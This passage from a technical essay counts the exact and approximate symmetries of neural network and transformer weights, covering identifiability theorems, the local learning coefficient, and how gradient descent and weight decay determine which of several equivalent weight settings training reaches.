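Within one plane, the matrices that commute with these rotations are rotations combined with a change of scale. For example, we can turn the query and key by the same angle, double the query and halve the key. Planes that rotate at different speeds can't mix. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leaves two free numbers per plane, or 128 per head instead of 16,384. Rotary encoding does not affect V and O, so a head keeps 128 + 16,384 = 16,512 free dimensions, or 0.8 percent of its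 weights. Position encodings that are added to the input vectors do not reduce the original freedom.

*GaugeQuant* (2026) describes a method that rotates a model's weights to make them easier to store at low precision. The method uses the freedom in V and O but ignores the freedom that rotary encoding leaves in Q and K, because it has too few parameters to be useful. Rotary encoding also means that key biases affect attention again, since a bias now contributes a different amount at each distance between query and key.

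Grouped-query attention ties heads together. Several heads keep their own Q and O but share one K and one V, which saves memory when the model generates text. If one head in a group changes its Q by S, the shared K must change to compensate, and then every other head in the group must apply the same S. Each group therefore has only as much continuous freedom as a single head had before. For an attention layer with 32 heads, the counts are:

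| Type of attention | Weights | Free dimensions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate heads | 67,108,864 | 1,048,576 | 1.6% |
| Separate heads, rotary | 67,108,864 | 528,384 | 0.8% |
| 8 groups of 4 heads | 41,943,040 | 262,144 | 0.6% |
| 8 groups of 4 heads, rotary | 41,943,040 | 132,096 | 0.3% |

Morrow applies this to Llama-2-70B, a language model from Meta with 64 heads of width 128 in 8 groups. Grouping alone reduces the freedom in Q and K from 1,048,576 dimensions per layer to 131,072. The model also uses rotary encoding, which reduces it further to 8 × 128 = 1,024 dimensions.

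### Gated units and the residual stream

A gated unit with incoming weights g and u and outgoing weights w adds φ(x·g)·(x·u)·w to the residual stream, where φ is the activation function. Multiplying u by any nonzero number and dividing w by the same number leaves this output unchanged. The number can be negative, unlike for a ReLU neuron. The gate weights g usually can't be rescaled, because the common choice φ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) doesn't grow in proportion to its input. Each unit therefore has one free dimension, and reordering the units doesn't change the layer's output.

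Units can't be mixed with one another the way the entries of a value vector can. The outgoing matrix could undo a rotation of the units' outputs, but, as *GaugeQuant* notes, the incoming weights can't fully absorb that rotation. The model would have to perform it as an extra step.

The largest single symmetry involves every layer at once. It takes two steps:

1. Fold the gains into the neighboring matrices. RMSNorm multiplies entry i of the vector by a gain, so we can multiply row i of every matrix that reads the result by that gain, and set the gain to 1.
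2. Choose a rotation U of the 4,096-dimensional space. Multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by U on the right, and every matrix that reads from it by Uᵀ on the left.

Every vector x in the residual stream becomes xU. RMSNorm still divides by the same number, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. Each reading matrix first undoes the rotation, so the scores for the next token don't change. The rotation has 4,096 × 4,095/2 = 8,386,560 free dimensions. They count only once for the whole model, because every layer adds its updates to the same vectors and so must use the same coordinates.

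In *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, François and Ravera (2026) write out this change of coordinates for the attention matrices. They caution that complete transformer blocks with biases, activation functions and LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, don't allow every change of coordinates. Of these, only LayerNorm restricts the rotation. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so the rotation must leave that average unchanged. The activation functions are unaffected because the incoming weights have already undone the rotation, and biases added to the residual stream can be rotated with it.

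Rotations are also restricted in models that use the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score the next token, because folding the last gain into the output matrix would change the input vectors too. If the last gains all differ in size, the only rotations that leave the model's output unchanged are those that reorder entries or flip their signs.

The survey by Zhao and colleagues includes two smaller symmetries, which come from normalization and softmax. RMSNorm removes a vector's overall scale, so multiplying everything written to the residual stream by one positive factor doesn't change the output, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero. If only the next-token probabilities count as output, adding the same vector to every token's column in the output matrix doesn't change the output either, because all the scores shift equally. This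 adds 4,096 free dimensions.

The whole-model total is easy to calculate for Llama-2-7B, which has 32 attention layers with 32 separate rotary heads each, and 32 feed-forward layers with 11,008 gated units each. The model has 6.74 billion weights.

| Source of freedom | Free dimensions |
| --- | --- |
| Attention heads (1,024 × 16,512) | 16,908,288 |
| Rotation of the residual stream | 8,386,560 |
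| Gated units (32 × 11,008) | 352,256 |
| Gains (65 × 4,096) | 266,240 |
| Total | 25,913,344 |

This is about 0.4 percent of the weights, so exact symmetries could explain only a small part of any large degeneracy, as in the feedforward example.

### Completeness for one attention layer

Tran and coauthors proved in 2025 that the weights of an ordinary attention layer are identifiable, and Tran and colleagues restate the theorem. It applies when all four matrices of every head have full rank (128 here) and no two heads have the same product QKᵀ, which is true of almost all weight settings. If two such layers give the same outputs on every sequence of vectors, they have the same number of heads and differ only in the order of the heads and the choice of S and T.

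The proof combines the two layers into one and reverses the sign of VO in every head of the second. The original layers compute the same function exactly when the combined layer always outputs zero. Heads with different products QKᵀ can't cancel each other, so each head in one layer must have a partner in the other with the same QKᵀ and VO. The factors of a full-rank product are unique up to an invertible matrix, which gives S and T. Tran and colleagues extend the approach to rotary encoding and find that the only symmetries are again rotating and scaling the 64 planes, the changes to V and O, and reordering the heads.

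Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, reach the same answer with and without rotary encoding. (In physics, a gauge symmetry is a change in the description of a system that leaves the system itself the same.) They assume full rank and a condition they call head-wise attention controllability. For a transformer with 110 million weights, they count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions, which is consistent with 12 layers of 12 heads with width 64. When they tested GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, changes allowed by these symmetries preserved the outputs to machine precision, while others caused large errors. These tests confirm that the symmetries are real, but only the proof can rule out further ones, since an experiment can't try every possible change.

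*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) proves that, for grouped-query attention, one S and one T per group account for all the freedom near a given weight setting. The proof also assumes full rank and distinct products QKᵀ, and it leaves out rotary encoding. The theorem is local, so it doesn't rule out a distant, unrelated setting that computes the same function.

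### Heads with the same attention pattern

The condition that no two heads share a product QKᵀ is necessary. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) show this in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* with a layer whose heads all have the same QKᵀ and therefore the same attention weights. The output then depends only on the sum of the heads' VO products, so no input can reveal how that sum is divided among the heads. For a single head, they prove that queries can recover its products exactly, unless the value part is zero.

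When two heads of width 128 have identical attention patterns, they act as one head with values of width 256. The freedom in V and O then grows from 2 × 128² = 32,768 dimensions to 256² = 65,536. This is like the duplicate tanh neurons that can share their outgoing weight in any proportion. A head whose VO product is zero is like a disconnected neuron, since its Q and K can be anything without affecting the output.

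### Complete transformers

All these theorems compare individual attention layers by their inputs and outputs. Someone who queries a complete model sees only the model's input and output, and a difference in one layer might compensate for a difference in another. For example, rotating the residual stream changes the function that each layer computes, but the changes cancel out and the model computes the same function.

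According to Nguyen and Montúfar, if the function of the whole network determines the function of each part, then the network has no continuous symmetries beyond those of its parts. This condition fails for a chain of plain matrix multiplications. It also fails for transformers with RMSNorm because of the residual rotation, at least when the parts are the individual layers.

Wang and Wang state that the symmetry group of a complete model is the product of the symmetry groups of its layers. That product doesn't contain the residual rotation, which has to change all layers together. It can therefore be the full symmetry group only if we treat the coordinates of the residual stream as fixed.

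*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) still described the identifiability of deep softmax attention as an open problem in May 2026. The problem concerns a stack of attention layers without normalization or skip connections (which add each update to the existing vector). The only case the paper lists as solved, by Henry and coauthors in 2025, has a single head per layer and no softmax. Nguyen and Montúfar's later theorem for grouped queries concerns a single layer, so it doesn't settle the question.

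Skip connections can also make the weights ambiguous. Shahverdi and colleagues point out that a layer whose update is zero has no effect, so the network behaves like a shallower one. If one of two layers of the same kind is inactive, the active one can occupy either position without changing the outputs. Such settings are exceptional, but no theorem here excludes other ambiguities at generic weights. The 25.9 million free dimensions of Llama-2-7B are therefore a minimum.

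## Theory of directions that barely change the output

Exact symmetries let a network's weights move without changing its output in only a small share of directions, about 0.2 percent in the 784-128-128-10 image classifier and 0.4 percent in Llama-2-7B. These symmetries come mostly from the architecture, so a network has them whether or not it has learned anything. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, calls them "boring". The more interesting freedom to change the weights depends on what the network has learned and on the data it processes.

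For example, suppose that 100 of the classifier's 784 input pixels are black, with value 0, in every image. The weights leading from those pixels only multiply zeros, so they can take any values without affecting the outputs on these images. Each pixel has 128 such weights, which gives 12,800 free directions, compared with 256 from rescaling. The theorems on exact symmetries exclude these 12,800 directions because changing the weights could change the output for an image in which one of those pixels is bright.

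### Measuring freedom by volume

Bushnaq and colleagues count this kind of freedom using the behavioral loss, which is the average squared difference between the outputs of the changed and original networks. The training loss is less suitable because two networks can make different mistakes and still have the same average loss, and because training often stops before it reaches a minimum. The behavioral loss is always at its minimum of zero at the trained weights, and any other weights with zero behavioral loss give the same outputs on all the data.

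Near the trained weights, we can usually approximate the behavioral loss by a quadratic function of the changes in the weights. The coefficients come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upward. A direction has zero curvature exactly when a small step along it leaves every output on the data unchanged to first order.

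The two-neuron network f has six weights. If every x in the data lies between 5 and 10, the falling neuron is always off, so small changes to its three weights don't affect the output. The rising neuron contributes the line 6x − 2, so its three weights affect the output only through the line's slope and intercept. The Hessian therefore has rank 2. If the data cover both sides of each neuron's kink, the rank is 4.

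The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the same freedom by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near the trained ones whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. For the loss w₁² + w₂², these weights fill a disk of radius √ε and area πε. If the loss is a sum of r squares, the region is about √ε wide in r directions and the loss does not limit it in the others, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(r/2). The LLC is the exponent of ε. For a purely quadratic loss, it is r/2, half the rank of the Hessian, so the LLC for f is 1 on the narrow data and 2 on the wide data.

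*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) adapted this definition from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's work on singular learning theory, the statistics of models in which different parameters can give the same predictions. The paper also interprets the LLC in bits. Halving a small tolerance ε divides the volume by 2 to the power of the LLC, so the LLC is the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that meet the stricter tolerance.

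The effective parameter count is twice the LLC of the behavioral loss. For f, which has six weights, this count is 2 on the narrow data and 4 on the wide data. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes a small network that can represent up to six features. When the network goes from representing five features to six, two more weights and a bias begin to matter, and the LLC rises by 3/2, from 7 to 8.5.

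If exact symmetries were the only source of freedom, the effective parameter count would be the number of parameters minus the number of symmetry dimensions. Graziani (2026) proves this in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* for networks that compute polynomials, at sufficiently well-behaved points.

### Quartic and crossing valleys

The Hessian can also overstate how freely weights can move. For a single weight with loss w⁴, the second derivative at zero is zero, so half the Hessian's rank is 0, as if the weight were completely free. But the loss is below ε only when w lies between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the weight can move by 0.1 in either direction, compared with 0.01 for the loss w².

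Valleys can also cross. Suppose a network contains a neuron a·tanh(bx) that contributes nothing to the output. Either a or b must be zero, so the settings with zero loss form two lines that cross where both are zero. Near the crossing, the neuron's output is about abx, and the behavioral loss is proportional to a²b². Starting from the crossing, we can change a or b without changing the output, but not both. All second derivatives of the loss are zero there, so judging by the Hessian alone, both weights would again appear free.

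Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calculates the volume for the loss a²b². In the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the region with loss below ε has an area of order √ε·log(1/ε). The LLC is the exponent of ε, 1/2. The multiplicity accounts for the logarithm and is 2 here; it is 1 when there is no logarithm. Lau and colleagues give an example with unequal powers, w₁²w₂⁴, whose LLC is 1/4.

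In general, half the rank of the Hessian is only a lower bound on the local learning coefficient (LLC). *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) argues that standard statistical methods that treat the loss as quadratic around a minimum are inappropriate for neural networks, because the networks' minima are degenerate.

### How the tolerance changes the count

Strictly, the LLC describes what happens as the tolerance ε shrinks to zero. But trained networks contain some noise, and we may want to treat two nearly identical functions as the same. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define an LLC at a chosen tolerance as the percentage change in V(ε) per one percent change in ε.

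Their example is a single weight with loss

L(w) = c²w² + w⁴

where c is small. The two terms are equal when w = c, and the loss is then 2c⁴. If ε is much larger than c⁴, the quartic term dominates, V(ε) is about 2ε^(1/4), and the LLC is close to 1/4. If ε is much smaller than c⁴, the quadratic term dominates, V(ε) is about 2√ε/c, and the LLC is close to 1/2. (The paper prints the threshold as c^(1/4), which is a slip.) In between, the LLC is

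(c² + w²)/(2c² + 4w²)

evaluated at the w where L(w) = ε. For c = 0.1, the threshold c⁴ is 0.0001:

| Tolerance ε | LLC at that tolerance | Effective parameter count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.251 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.262 | 0.52 |
| 0.0002 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| 0.000001 | 0.495 | 0.99 |

The tolerance also affects the effective parameter count in purely quadratic valleys. For example, the Hessian of the loss w₁² + 0.000001·w₂² has rank 2 regardless of the tolerance. If both weights are confined between −1 and 1, then at a tolerance of 0.0001, w₂ can take any value in its range, so the effective parameter count is about 1. At tolerances far below 0.000001, both weights matter and the count is 2.

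There is no agreed way to choose the tolerance. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest letting it depend on the question. For example, if someone trains several networks on the same task from different random starting weights, the tolerance could match the typical difference between them.

### Three sources of freedom

By the chain rule, the derivative of an output with respect to the weight from neuron j to neuron i in the next layer is the activation of neuron j times the derivative of the output with respect to neuron i's weighted sum. We call the second factor the output gradient at neuron i. Bushnaq and colleagues derive one source of degeneracy from each factor and a third from the way ReLU neurons switch on and off. They don't claim the list is complete.

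**Linearly dependent activations.** Suppose the activations a₁, a₂, … in a layer satisfy c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … = 0 on every input in the data. Adding t·c₁, t·c₂, … to the incoming weights of a neuron in the next layer then leaves its weighted sum unchanged for any t. This works separately for each neuron, so each dependency gives as many free directions as the next layer has neurons. The simplest case is a pixel that is always black, which has the dependency a₁ = 0 and gives 128 free directions when the next layer has 128 neurons.

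Hidden activations are rarely exactly linearly dependent, but some linear combinations of them may stay close to zero. If a combination has typical size s, changing its weight by δ shifts the next neuron's sum by about δs. The behavioral loss is then of order δ²s², so δ can reach about √ε/s before the loss exceeds order ε. If s is much smaller than √ε, the weight is effectively unconstrained.

**Linearly dependent output gradients.** Suppose that changing the weighted sums of one or more neurons in a layer, in a fixed proportion, has no first-order effect on any output for any input in the data. We can make this change by adjusting the weights from any one neuron in the previous layer, or by adjusting the biases. Each dependency therefore gives one zero-curvature direction for each neuron in the previous layer, plus one for the biases. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero,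 its incoming weights and bias can all change without affecting the output.

Unlike the first source, this one may give directions that are flat only to second order. Suppose two identical tanh neurons have the same outgoing weight. Raising one neuron's weighted input sum by s and lowering the other's by s has no first-order effect on their total output, but generally changes it by order s². The behavioral loss then grows as s⁴, so the weights can move further than if it grew as s², but they are not completely free.

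**ReLU neurons that switch on together.** Take the function ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2), and suppose that every x in the data is either below 0 or above 5. Both neurons are then on or both are off. While they are on, each simply passes on its weighted sum, so we can add a tenth of the second sum to the first and compensate in the second neuron's outgoing weight:

ReLU(1.1x − 1.2) + 0.9·ReLU(x − 2)

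At x = 6, the original gives 5 + 4 = 9 and the altered version gives 5.4 + 3.6 = 9. Both give 0 for every x below 0. Always-active neurons can be blended in the same way, but here the neurons only need to be active on the same data points.

In a block of k neurons that switch on together, we can blend every neuron into every other. The blending matrix has k² entries, so a block generally has k² free directions. Of these, k are the ordinary rescalings. If no two of a layer's 128 neurons share an on-off pattern, the layer has only its 128 rescalings. Sixteen blocks of eight neurons would give 16 × 64 = 1,024 free directions, and one block of 128 would give 16,384. If the weighted sums in a block are linearly dependent, the block adds fewer directions, because the first source already accounts for some of them.

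Similarly, if two attention heads have matching attention patterns on the data, they can share their value and output weights without changing the outputs on that data, even if their patterns differ on other inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues use these sources of degeneracy to design the interaction basis, a new set of coordinates for a network that is meant to make its computation easier to understand.

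### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

These counts hold for any weights that meet the conditions, regardless of how training reached them. Singular learning theory also gives a reason to expect degeneracy in trained networks, but its main theorems concern Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every weight setting and raises or lowers it according to how well that setting predicts each training example. After n examples, the probability of a setting is proportional to its starting probability times e^(−nL), where L is its average loss on the examples.

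Within a region of weight space, only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the region's minimum keep much probability. Their volume is roughly n^(−λ), where λ is the region's LLC. The total probability of the region is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−nL)·n^(−λ), with L now the minimum loss. Taking the negative logarithm gives

nL + λ·log n

which is the leading part of Watanabe's formula for the free energy. The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability.

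Suppose two regions fit the data equally well and have LLCs of 100 and 110. With 10,000 examples, the more degenerate region is favored by a factor of about 10,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰, apart from constants. It would still be favored if its loss were higher by up to 10·log(10,000)/10,000, or about 0.009. With a million examples, that margin falls to about 0.00014. A Bayesian learner therefore moves to more complex solutions with lower loss as the number of examples grows. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, Watanabe's theory also predicts an average error on new data of about λ/n, so more degenerate solutions generalize better.

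Gradient descent follows a single path through weight space and doesn't weight regions by volume. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason in advance to expect such methods to prefer degenerate solutions. A comment on Joar Skalse's post *my criticism of singular learning theory* says that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorize the examples even though they could learn a general rule, and that this is hard to explain unless training clearly differs from Bayesian sampling.

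Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is also not a faithful Bayesian sampler, because its noise is of the wrong kind. Each step uses a small random batch of examples, and the simplest link to Bayesian learning treats the resulting noise as equally strong in all directions, which is called Langevin noise. In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) compare SGD with Langevin noise on a model with two weights whose product determines the output. Langevin noise makes the weights drift ever further along the valley of equivalent settings, while SGD draws them toward a particular point in it. This result doesn't show whether SGD tends to reach valleys with a lower LLC, because all the settings in this valley have the same LLC. Rescaling connects them, and Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of the weights preserve the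 LLC.

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models late training as diffusion through a porous material. If batches are large, noise is roughly uniform and the local learning coefficient (LLC) is nearly constant within a region of weight space, then the long-run distribution of the weights in that region is a tempered Bayesian posterior, limited to the weights that SGD can reach. Tempering makes loss differences count for more or less than they would in the ordinary posterior. The paper's experiments support this model, but it does not predict which region training enters.

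Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, study how long training stays in a region. They consider two separate sets of minima with equal loss, with a single pass between them. Under Langevin noise at a low temperature T (a measure of its strength), the average time to leave the first set is proportional to

T^(λ − d/2)·e^(h/T)

when the multiplicity is 1, where d is the number of weights and h is the height of the pass. With T = 0.001 and the same d and h, lowering λ by 1 makes the stay about 1,000 times longer, apart from constant factors. The proof doesn't cover SGD, whose noise varies from place to place and has a preferred direction.

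Another objection applies even to perfect Bayesian learning. In the post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning…* (SLT is singular learning theory), Dmitry Vaintrob points out that Watanabe's formula holds in the limit of infinite data. In that limit, even the slightest imperfection in a degenerate solution eventually becomes detectable, and only the small contribution from the architecture's symmetries remains. For example, the LLC of the loss c²w² + w⁴ rises to the ordinary value of 1/2 once the tolerance is low enough.

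The LLC at a chosen tolerance avoids part of this problem, because it counts directions that are flat enough to matter in practice. But Vaintrob also argues that real networks may have no clear boundary between flat and steep directions. The singular values of a typical weight matrix, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, fall off gradually, so any cutoff for treating the smaller ones as zero would be arbitrary. The effective parameter count would then keep rising as the tolerance fell. The theory doesn't settle how degenerate SGD-trained networks are, so researchers have to measure it.

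### Chosen inputs can reveal free weights

A weight that has no effect on the network's output for the data can still affect its output for other inputs. If a pixel is black in every image in the data, someone can learn about its weights by submitting an image in which it is bright. This changes each first-layer neuron's weighted sum by the pixel's brightness times the weight from that pixel to the neuron, and the outputs can reveal those changes. Similarly, the two versions of the function with neurons at 1 and 2 agree on all the data, but at x = 1.5, where only the first neuron is on, the original returns 0.5 and the altered version returns 0.45.

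Chosen inputs also help with weights that are only approximately free. Suppose a neuron's activation never exceeds 0.0001 on the data. An error of 0.1 in one of its outgoing weights then shifts the next neuron's sum by at most 0.00001, which rounding the outputs could easily hide. An input that raises the activation to 1 makes the shift 10,000 times larger.

Many training methods include weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. As Bushnaq and colleagues note, it pushes weights that don't affect the network's output on the training data toward zero, so the network becomes insensitive to directions absent from that data. Queries can still recover these weights, but their values will be close to zero.

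Hidden layers are harder to test this way because someone querying a network controls only its input. Separating two hidden neurons that switch on together requires an input that activates only one of them, and the earlier layers may make such an input hard to find. If none exists, blending the neurons leaves the function the same everywhere, so no query can determine how their weights were originally divided.

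## Which of the equivalent settings training picks

An outsider can't tell from a network's outputs which of the equivalent settings it has, but may also know how it was trained. Training usually starts from random weights drawn from a standard distribution and uses a standard algorithm. If this process reaches some of the equivalent settings more often than others, knowing how the network was trained helps the outsider guess its weights.

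### What gradient descent conserves

Take one ReLU neuron. Let w be the list of its incoming weights, bias included, and a the list of its outgoing weights. Multiplying w by k and dividing a by k leaves the loss L unchanged for every positive k, so the derivative of the loss with respect to k is zero. At k = 1 this gives

w·∂L/∂w − a·∂L/∂a = 0

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It changes w at the rate −∂L/∂w and a at the rate −∂L/∂a, so

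d/dt (|w|² − |a|²) = −2(w·∂L/∂w − a·∂L/∂a) = 0

where |w|² is the sum of the squares of the incoming weights. The difference |w|² − |a|², the neuron's imbalance, therefore keeps its starting value throughout training, whatever the data. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove this for every hidden neuron of a ReLU network of any depth.

The rising neuron of f can have any weights of the form (3k, −k, 2/k), and its imbalance is 10k² − 4/k². The imbalance increases with k, so each value corresponds to exactly one k. The original weights (3, −1, 2) have an imbalance of 6, and the rescaled weights (6, −2, 1) have an imbalance of 39. If gradient flow produced the network and we knew that this neuron started with an imbalance of 6, we could tell that its weights were (3, −1, 2).

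Nguyen and Montúfar work out an even simpler case, a network that multiplies its input by two weights. Suppose the weights start at 5 and 1, and the network must learn to multiply by 35. Many pairs of positive numbers have the product 35, but gradient flow keeps the difference of the weights' squares at 25 − 1 = 24, so it can only end at 7 and 5.

An outsider rarely knows the starting weights, but may know how they were drawn. One common scheme (He or Kaiming initialization) sets the biases to zero and gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. In the 784-128-128-10 classifier, a neuron in the first hidden layer starts with |w|² and |a|² both close to 2, and an imbalance of 0, give or take 0.27. A neuron in the second hidden layer feeds only ten outputs, so its |a|² starts at about 0.16 and its imbalance at about 1.84, give or take 0.26. Under gradient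 flow, these imbalances would still be good estimates at the end of training.

### Finite steps and Adam

A real step has a finite length, the learning rate η. It changes |w|² by

−2η·w·∂L/∂w + η²·|∂L/∂w|²

The first term cancels against the matching term for a, but the second doesn't, so each step changes the imbalance by η²(|∂L/∂w|² − |∂L/∂a|²). The cancellation also holds with random batches of data, because rescaling leaves the loss on each batch unchanged. Du and colleagues' proof for small steps covers a simpler problem, splitting a matrix into two factors. If the steps shrink slightly faster than one over the square root of the step number, the sum of their squares is finite and the imbalance stays small.

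*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) tested the finite-step theory on VGG-16, an image classifier, trained with SGD. Over 100 passes through the data, the imbalance between two neighboring layers drifted almost exactly as the theory predicted. The prediction requires the gradient sizes throughout training, which an outsider wouldn't have.

Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, violates the conservation law even with infinitely small steps. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Suppose a neuron has one incoming weight of 3, with gradient 2, and one outgoing weight of 2, with gradient 3. The identity holds because 3·2 − 2·3 = 0. If Adam scales both gradients to 1, the imbalance changes at a rate of −2(3·1 − 2·1) = −2.

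### Balance under an L2 penalty

Many training runs add an L2 penalty to the loss, equal to λ/2 times the sum of all squared weights. This adds λw to the gradient for w and λa to the gradient for a. The terms from the original loss still cancel, which leaves

d/dt (|w|² − |a|²) = −2λ(|w|² − |a|²)

The imbalance therefore decays as e^(−2λt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Kunin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and about 39,000 steps, so t was about 3,900. With λ = 0.0001, a neuron would keep 46 percent of its starting imbalance. With λ = 0.005, it would keep about 10⁻¹⁷ of it, less than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

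The penalty that erases the trace of the initialization also makes the scale easier to guess, because it leaves every neuron with |w|² = |a|². For the rising neuron of f, this means 10k² = 4/k², which gives the weights (2.39, −0.80, 2.51). The falling neuron's weights become (−1.10, 4.40, 4.54). The fiber of f shrinks from two infinite sheets to two points, one for each order of the neurons.

A guess that the incoming and outgoing weights are balanced may need two adjustments. Many training runs leave biases out of the penalty, so the balance is between the outgoing weights and the incoming weights without the bias. Finite steps also keep creating new imbalance. The imbalance settles where weight decay removes it as fast as the steps create it, at about η/(2λ) times the average difference between the squared gradients of the two sets of weights, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight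 decay coefficient. The smaller λ is, the further the imbalance can be from zero.

### Attention factors

For the queries and keys of an attention head without rotary encoding, the conserved quantity is a matrix, QᵀQ − KᵀK. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves that every entry of this matrix decays as e^(−2λt) under an L2 penalty, so training tends toward QᵀQ = KᵀK.

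Balance restricts the matrices S that can turn Q into QS and K into K(S⁻¹)ᵀ. Suppose Q and K are balanced, and write M for QᵀQ = KᵀK. The new pair is balanced only if

SᵀMS = S⁻¹M(S⁻¹)ᵀ

Multiplying by S on the left and Sᵀ on the right turns this into

(SSᵀ)M(SSᵀ) = M

If p and m are positive numbers, p·m·p = m only when p = 1. Similarly, if Q and K have full rank, SSᵀ must be the identity matrix, so S is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. For a head width of 128, this reduces the number of free dimensions from 16,384 to 128 × 127/2 = 8,128. The same holds for V and O.

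Splitting QKᵀ into its singular directions, each with a strength σ, also shows this. Balance divides every strength evenly, with √σ in Q and √σ in K. It doesn't determine how the directions are assigned to the head's 128 coordinates, so the rotation remains free.

With rotary encoding, balance fixes the scale in each of the 64 planes and leaves the angle free. Exact balance would reduce the number of free dimensions in Llama-2-7B's attention heads from 16.9 million to 8.4 million. Nguyen and Montúfar show that in grouped-query attention, the conserved matrix is the sum of QᵀQ over the heads of a group, minus KᵀK for their shared key. Under a penalty, the squared norm of the shared key matrix would therefore come to equal the sum of the squared norms of the group's query matrices.

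Nguyen and Montúfar also trained a small language model on Shakespeare for 20,000 steps of plain SGD, with no weight decay. They compared the drift of the conserved differences with that of the corresponding sums, such as QᵀQ + KᵀK, which no conservation law covers. Many of the differences drifted less than the sums, especially for queries and keys. For values and outputs in two of the six layers, this held only for the first 5,000 steps. So even under plain SGD, the weights can retain less information about their initialization as training continues.

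### Symmetries that conserve nothing

Balance does not constrain rotations because they have no conserved quantity. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that every conservation law comes from a continuous symmetry, in that moving the weights in the direction that increases the conserved quantity fastest does not change the loss. For rescaling, this direction increases w and decreases a, which raises |w|² − |a|². For rotation, no such quantity can exist, because it would have to rise all the way around the circle and yet return to its starting value when the weights do.

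A product of two 2 × 2 matrices has four independent symmetry directions and three conservation laws. If training makes the product multiply every input by a fixed number, the starting values of the three conserved quantities determine the singular values of both trained matrices, but not their common rotation.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues examine the additional symmetries of ReLU networks with two hidden layers. Neurons that are always active behave like a linear layer, so they have a conserved matrix similar to the one for attention. This matrix stays constant only while the signs of the weights keep those neurons active.

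The freedom to move a hidden fold does not give a conserved quantity. In the example ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) − 4), raising the first neuron's bias by t and lowering the second-layer bias by 2t leaves the function unchanged, within limits. The factor 2 is the weight v between the two neurons. A conserved quantity would have to change at the rate −v with the second-layer bias, which is impossible because it also could not depend on v.

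An L2 penalty can still remove a freedom that has no conservation law. At a minimum of the penalized loss, no small move along the fiber can reduce the sum of squares. In the hidden-fold example, with the other weights fixed, the squared biases add up to t² + (4 + 2t)². This sum is smallest at t = −1.6, where the biases are −1.6 and −0.8 instead of the original 0 and −4. The penalty doesn't remove rotational freedom, because rotations don't change the sum of squares.

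| Change of the weights | Conserved under gradient flow | Still free under an L2 penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescaling a ReLU neuron | Incoming minus outgoing squared norm | Nothing |
| Mixing a head's queries and keys (no rotary encoding) | QᵀQ − KᵀK | Rotations and reflections |
| Blending always-active neurons | A similar matrix, while they stay always active | Small rotations |
| Moving a hidden fold | Nothing | Nothing, if the penalty includes biases |
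| Reordering neurons | Nothing | Any order |

### What the recipe can't tell

Knowing the training recipe doesn't help recover the order of the neurons. If we reorder the neurons of the starting network and train it on the same data, every training step is the same apart from the order, so the trained network comes out reordered in the same way. The usual initialization is equally likely to draw either starting network, so every order is equally likely at the end. For a layer of 128 neurons, a guess at their order has one chance in 128!, or about 4 × 10²¹⁵, of being right.

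The argument also works for rotations of a head if the starting weights come from a normal distribution and the optimizer is SGD, with or without an L2 penalty. Adam treats each coordinate separately, so it could favor some rotations over others. But it applies the same rule to every coordinate, and reordering a head's 128 coordinates or flipping their signs still gives equally likely results. Without rotary encoding, that leaves about 10²⁵⁴ possibilities for the queries and keys of a single head.

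An outsider would learn far more from the actual starting weights than from the recipe. Suppose a network was trained by gradient flow without a penalty, and its neurons were then reordered but not rescaled. Someone with the starting weights and the trained file could match each neuron to its origin by its imbalance. Someone with only query access couldn't do this, because the outputs don't determine the imbalance.

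### AdamW and real models

Most large language models are trained with AdamW, which takes an Adam step on the original loss and separately shrinks every weight by a small fraction. This weight decay isn't an L2 penalty, but Kobayashi and colleagues show that the resting points of AdamW match those of an L2 penalty when the gradients are much smaller than ε, a constant that prevents division by zero. They set ε to 10⁻⁸ in their language-model experiments. The noise in gradients from random batches is usually larger than that, so we can infer little about real training from this result.

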